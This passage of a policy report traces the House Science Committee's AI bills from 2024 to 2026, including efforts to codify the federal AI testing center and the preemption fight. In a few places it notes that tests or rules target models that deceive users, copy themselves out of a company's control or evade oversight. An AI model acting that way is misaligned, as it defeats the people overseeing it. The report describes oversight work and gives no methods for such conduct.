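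The members supported the institute and wanted NIST to build the science they thought was missing. In February 2024, Stevens and Obernolte led a request for an additional $10 million to set up the institute, and Lofgren also signed the request (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

Senate Republicans took a more partisan approach to RAND. In September 2024, Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), demanded that RAND list its staff who had worked on the executive order. He treated the order as part of a plan to censor Americans, an accusation the House members had not made in their complaint.

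### Lofgren against California's SB 1047

In August 2024, Lofgren used the argument about immature science again, this time against California's SB 1047. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same computing threshold Matheny had suggested to the committee. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

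In a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, Lofgren argued that nobody yet had reliable ways to test for such dangers. NIST was still working on the guidance companies would need, so California would be enforcing standards that did not exist. She also thought the bill gave too much weight to hypothetical catastrophes and too little to harms already visible, such as discrimination and deepfakes. A week later, she and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed.

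Wiener and his supporters, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied that the bill did not prescribe particular tests. They said it would require the largest developers to do what they had already promised voluntarily, and make them answerable if they were careless. Congress had passed no comparable law, and Wiener and his supporters saw no reason for California to wait for one.

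The disagreement was about what to do while the tests are poor. Lofgren's argument works well against a law that requires models to pass a safety test, because a bad test would block safe models and approve dangerous ones. It is weaker against a law that requires a company to write a safety plan and follow it, which the company can do with whatever tests it has. Such a law might also improve the tests by giving companies a reason to invest in them.

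Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost, and so might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also wanted rules with a better empirical basis. This was close to Lofgren's position, but he had heard similar arguments from much of the technology industry, so her letter probably played at most a small part in the decision. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but omits SB 1047's audit requirements and liability for catastrophes.

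### Letters from Democrats alone

After Trump returned to office in 2025, Lofgren was writing to an administration of the other party, usually without Republican signatures.

In February 2025, NIST staff expected the agency to lose 497 positions, according to an Axios report summarized in *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*. The plan was to dismiss probationary employees, who are usually in their first year and easier to fire. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. It had only about 30 employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025), and many had skills that AI companies would pay far more for.

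The committee's Democrats protested in writing, but the administration does not appear to have answered them publicly. The institute survived, and its request for possible contractors came out two weeks after the Axios report. The request covered tests of whether models could automate AI research, deceive their users or copy themselves out of a company's control. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a more commercial focus, though it would still evaluate safety, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Nothing public suggests that the Democrats' letters affected that decision.

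The 2026 dispute over NSF's money shows more clearly how little the minority can do with a letter. At a committee hearing on July 22, Lofgren asked OSTP director Michael Kratsios what had happened to nearly $1 billion that she said the administration was taking back from NSF's research directorates. She also asked whether any of it was paying for the $5 billion in commitments the White House had announced that morning, which FedScoop linked to the Genesis Mission, the president's AI-for-science program. Kratsios said he was not familiar with the details and referred her to NSF.

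George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked whether anyone at OSTP was involved in approving NSF grants. Kratsios denied any involvement in "individual grant-level decisions". When Whitesides asked about decisions on groups of grants, Kratsios said he did not know what that meant.

Two days later, Nature reported that $300 million from NSF's mathematics and physical sciences budget was going to an OSTP-led program called Grand Research Challenges. On August 6, Lofgren and Whitesides wrote to Kratsios that he had apparently misled the committee, and asked for a briefing by August 14 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026). They said that OSTP was influencing NSF's funding announcements and perhaps some of its grants, and that NSF was 30–40% behind the previous year's pace in paying out money. The 30–40% figure came from a public grant tracker, but the claim about OSTP's influence relied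 partly on documents the Democrats did not release. Kratsios's answers at the hearing were evasive, though they do not prove he lied.

The letter included an unusually frank admission that "we lack the ability to compel you to be forthright". OSTP does not appear to have responded publicly.

NIST had been far more responsive in 2023, and party only partly explains the difference. The committee's chair, who had subpoena power, and its senior Democrat both signed the December letter, and they were asking for something NIST could easily give. NIST also answered to a Democratic president. In 2026, Lofgren had no Republican cosigner and was asking the White House to explain a program it wanted to keep.

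The November 2026 election changed the first of these conditions. On November 12, Lofgren sent preservation notices, which asked for no reply. She warned companies and individuals that destroying records might count as "deliberate obstruction of Congress's power of inquiry", and reminded agencies of their existing duties under the Federal Records Act, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). The named recipients include a rare-earths company and two climate scientists, so AI was not the main subject. But she also wrote to agencies that the committee oversees, and a Democratic chair would have an obvious interest in records of the NSF dispute.

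## Attempts to write the federal AI testing center into law, 2024 to 2026

CAISI, the federal AI testing center, still has no statute of its own, and the Commerce Department could probably close it without a vote of Congress. In 2024 and again in 2026, House Science approved a bill to establish the center in statute and another to do the same for NAIRR, the shared computing resource for researchers. The 2024 bills expired when that Congress ended, and the 2026 bills will expire on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first.

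### September 2024: nine bills in ninety minutes

On September 11, 2024, the committee approved nine AI bills by voice vote. Zoe Lofgren noted at the markup that nine bills and ten amendments had taken an hour and a half, according to the transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024). The markup went quickly because the two parties had agreed on the bills and amendments beforehand. Frank Lucas, then the chair, assured members that the bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements".

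The AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) would have established a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu wrote the bill, and Lucas and Lofgren cosponsored it. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but also from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules.

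Lofgren voted for the bill but thought that renaming the AI Safety Institute would cause needless confusion. She also thought $10 million was far too little when Britain was spending ten times as much on its own institute. Haley Stevens offered an amendment on the funding, then withdrew it to keep the markup on track. Lucas said the amendment would have removed the dollar figure and handed NIST "a blank check". He called $10 million more than enough, since it matched the institute's 2024 appropriation and was double what NIST had spent that year on all its AI work. Those two figures are hard to reconcile unless NIST had left much of the institute's money unspent.

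The CREATE AI Act (H.R. 5077) would have made NAIRR permanent. NSF's pilot, which offered computing power, data, software and training, was due to last two years, according to Axios. Obernolte argued that universities were being priced out of AI research. He said the latest version of ChatGPT had cost over $100 million to train and the next generation of models might cost over $1 billion. He also wanted more of the research to happen where scientists publish openly and review each other's work. In a December 2023 letter to NIST, he and five colleagues had said that such publication and review were lacking in AI safety research.

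Shared computing resources were unlikely to let a university match a billion-dollar training run, but a good deal of safety research, such as finding out how existing models fail, needs much less computing power than building a new model.

On July 31, the Senate Commerce Committee had already approved its own CREATE AI Act and a bill to establish the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024). With committees in both chambers in favor, the two proposals had a plausible path into law that fall, but neither became law. The Congressional Budget Office did not send its cost estimate for H.R. 9497 until December 18, according to LegiStorm's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), about two weeks before the Congress ended.

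### The task force, the new chair and the White House

Obernolte and Lieu also led the Bipartisan House AI Task Force, which Speaker Mike Johnson launched early in 2024. Several House Science members served on it, including Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon. Its final report came out in December 2024, too late to help the bills. The report supported both NAIRR and NIST's work on evaluating AI, and Obernolte used it as the basis for his next attempt.

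Brian Babin became chair in January 2025. Axios' *Key House tech panels take shape* (2025) expected him to focus on competition with China and on cutting red tape. The CREATE AI Act was reintroduced in March as H.R. 2385 and remained in committee for more than a year. By July, Axios (2025) described it as stalled "despite once being seen as an easy lift", and questioned how well the government could run NAIRR after deep cuts at NSF. President Trump's AI Action Plan endorsed NAIRR the same month, which gave Republicans a reason to take the bill up again.

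After the center was renamed CAISI in 2025, it was still unclear whether the administration wanted Congress to make the Biden-era body permanent. OSTP director Michael Kratsios settled the question at a committee hearing on January 14, 2026, calling codification of CAISI an "important part of the larger AI agenda", according to MeriTalk. Obernolte told him it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to start a new agency for the same work. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was also pleased that the administration had kept the center, GovExec (2026) reported.

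Kratsios wanted CAISI to concentrate on technical standards. Obernolte placed more emphasis on testing models, so that the agencies that regulate medicine or aviation, for example, could use its methods. In February, Babin requested a review of AI laws.

### June 2026: which proposals returned

The committee approved ten AI bills on June 25, 2026, this time with recorded votes. Five of them had nearly the same names or purposes as bills from 2024, and a sixth addressed a similar subject.

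| 2024 bill | Closest 2026 bill | 2026 vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | 29–0 |
| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 5077) | CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | 29–0 |
| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 9402) | NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) | 33–0 |
| LIFT AI Act, on AI literacy in schools (H.R. 9211) | LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) | 34–1 |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9215) | Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) | 35–0 |
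| AI Development Practices Act, on describing AI systems in a standard way (H.R. 9466) | READ AI Models Act, on templates for documenting models (H.R. 6461) | 35–0 |
| Expanding AI Voices Act, on research at less wealthy institutions (H.R. 9403) | None; an amendment on the same NSF program failed | – |
| Bills on small businesses (H.R. 9197) and DNA screening (H.R. 9194) | None | – |

The four new bills covered federal data for training AI, labeling of AI-generated content, data centers' energy and water use, and reporting of flaws in AI systems. The bill on reporting flaws, H.R. 9333, matters most for safety. It would set up a voluntary NIST program to collect reports of AI failures and vulnerabilities in a national database, according to the committee's markup records.

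Two ideas that had passed easily in 2024 failed in 2026. Valerie Foushee's amendment to codify ExpandAI, an NSF program, lost on a recorded vote, even though Lucas had cosponsored the Expanding AI Voices Act, which built on that program. An amendment by Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, to allow up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools also lost on a recorded vote, although the 2024 education bill had included such centers.

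### How the proposed center changed

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 a week before the markup. Foushee and Babin were among his cosponsors, so the bill had the chair's support from the start. The comparison below uses the U.S. House's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), the earlier bill as introduced, and the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the full replacement text that members then amended.

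| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Main concerns | Reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety | National and economic security risks; US leadership in AI |
| Director | The head of NIST or a designee | A separate director, appointed within three months |
| Testing | May evaluate AI systems | Must evaluate American systems and those of foreign adversaries |
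| Outside groups | A required consortium of companies, researchers and civil society | Consultation with companies, academics and nonprofits |
| Authorized funding | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 |
| Expiry | Six years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

The word "safety" occurs throughout the 2024 bill and nowhere in the 2026 substitute. The later bill, H.R. 9363, would still create the stronger testing center, because it would require the center to conduct evaluations. The 2024 bill made them optional, as the 2020 Act had done with NIST's measurement research. The substitute's drafters overlooked a line for the table of contents, which still has the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

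The director would have to offer companies voluntary agreements for testing their models, in classified settings if necessary. The tests would cover risks to national or economic security, including whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The center would also work on defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and attempts to copy or tamper with models. It would track whether companies were adopting voluntary standards. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council.

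Neither version lets the center regulate anyone or make a company submit a model. Both also bar federal, state and local governments from using information a company gives the center to regulate that company. The 2026 text also exempts the information from public records requests and requires the company's consent before publication. Companies would share much less without some such protection. But the center could learn of a serious danger from a developer's own files, and a regulator would then have to establish the same facts some other way. The director may publish the center's evaluations, but the text doesn't specify whether results from a model that a company handed over count as the company's information.

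Members added three more subjects at the markup, all by voice vote:

- Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added standards for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.
- Foushee added research on explainability and interpretability, which try to show why a model produces a given output and what is happening inside it.
- George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added a duty to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

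The Whitesides amendment is the most significant of the three. If AI systems speed up their own development, the government may have less time to respond to each new danger, and it would need measurements to detect this. In 2025, the institute had sought contractors to test for this ability, but the amendment would make the subject part of its legal duties. Foushee withdrew another amendment, on assessing AI's risks to children.

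### The $100 million amendment

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for six years. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for so many duties and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed and that the answer should be clearer before a floor vote.

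That explanation is incomplete, because three weeks earlier Obernolte had released a broader draft bill that authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal 2027 through 2029, as FedScoop reported. Babin gave a more convincing reason in his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee. He thought the right figure might be even higher than the amendments proposed, but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He seems to have feared that a large number would reduce support for the bill later.

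Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on how many technical experts the center could hire outside the normal civil service rules. The substitute sets that limit at 15 and lets the center pay these experts as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte again said that the right number was unclear. Fifteen is very few for a center that would have to test leading American and foreign models, write standards and track progress across the field, though it could hire other staff under ordinary rules.

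The years for which the bill authorizes money also don't match its expiry date. If the bill became law in December 2026, the center's legal basis would end in December 2031, about three months into the last funded year.

### The data center amendment that was never offered

Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned an amendment to the data center bill, H.R. 9372, that would let NIST study how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She gave up the amendment. She told the committee that "the majority threatened to pull the bill" if she offered it, Roll Call reported, but she did not know whether the threat came from Babin or his staff. Babin replied that he encouraged robust debate but that members should never assume the committee would automatically consider an amendment.

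He did not say in his reply whether anyone had made the threat. It would have been effective, since the minority wanted this bill. Rep. Zoe Lofgren welcomed the package in her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), but complained that Republicans had voted down or blocked Democratic proposals on data centers, young people's exposure to AI and community colleges. The committee still passed eight of the ten bills unanimously, but its members no longer settled every amendment in advance as they had in 2024.

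### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's larger aim is a national law for AI developers. On June 4, 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined provisions on CAISI and NAIRR with binding safety rules and preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state laws.

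Under the draft, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have to cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the chance that a model evades oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require outside audits, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026).

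In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a national maximum, just when states might need to respond to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

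Supporters answer that one national rule is clearer for developers and covers people in every state, including the many without a frontier safety law. The three-year limit also makes the draft less drastic than permanent preemption. Still, for a company that already complies with California's SB 53, the draft would mainly add audits and heavier penalties. States would lose the power to go further for three years, during which AI could change a great deal. Carson's objection is strong unless Congress is prepared to update the federal rules quickly, and its record since 2024 gives little reason to expect that.

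The package also put the testing center at risk. Carson's group had endorsed the center in 2024, and by June 2026 it was running advertisements in Massachusetts against preemption. H.R. 9363 let members support the center without taking a position on state laws.

On July 23, Obernolte also moved the rules for developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its five original cosponsors included Trahan and Florida Republican Scott Franklin. The bill would set requirements, varying by developer size, for risk management, independent audits and incident reports. Franklin said it would apply to companies making substantial investments in AI research and development, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In their summary, the sponsors promise uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state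 rules, so the dispute over preemption is likely to continue with this bill.

Obernolte sits on both Energy and Commerce and House Science, which helps explain why he has been able to work on binding rules for companies as well as on NIST and NSF programs.

### Where the bills stand

None of the ten bills had reached the House floor by September 17, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, and none appears to have had a floor vote since. The FRONTIER Act was further behind. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat on House Science, was pushing for a September markup and for new language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. On September 16, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders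 to act on AI immediately.

The most plausible remaining route is the annual defense bill, through which the National AI Initiative Act became law. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version for 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators can add provisions when they merge the two versions. A spending law could keep CAISI running for another year but would not by itself give it permanent duties.

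Mintz saw the June markup as groundwork for more substantive AI oversight. It may be, but the committee had done much of the same work in 2024 and lost it when that Congress ended. On December 1, with about a month left in the current Congress, Obernolte's subcommittee scheduled a hearing on how AI is improving American lives.

### Lofgren's plans for 2027

If Lofgren becomes chair in January, she will probably inherit these proposals, still not enacted. She said in June that she hoped all ten bills would reach the president's desk, and she has wanted more money for the center since 2024. However, she told FedScoop that politicization could make AI bills trickier than those on quantum technology and fusion. She can still work with Obernolte; the two introduced a fusion bill together in September.

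Her promise of "responsible regulations" for AI is consistent with her statement at the 2024 markup that some regulation might eventually be necessary and that NIST's expertise would have to inform it. A better-funded testing center would be a natural first step, and her own committee could write that legislation. She would need Energy and Commerce, whose top Democrat is Frank Pallone of New Jersey, for the regulations themselves. The two could work on this together in a House Democratic commission on AI. They are its ex officio co-chairs, and the party set it up to meet throughout 2026, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025).
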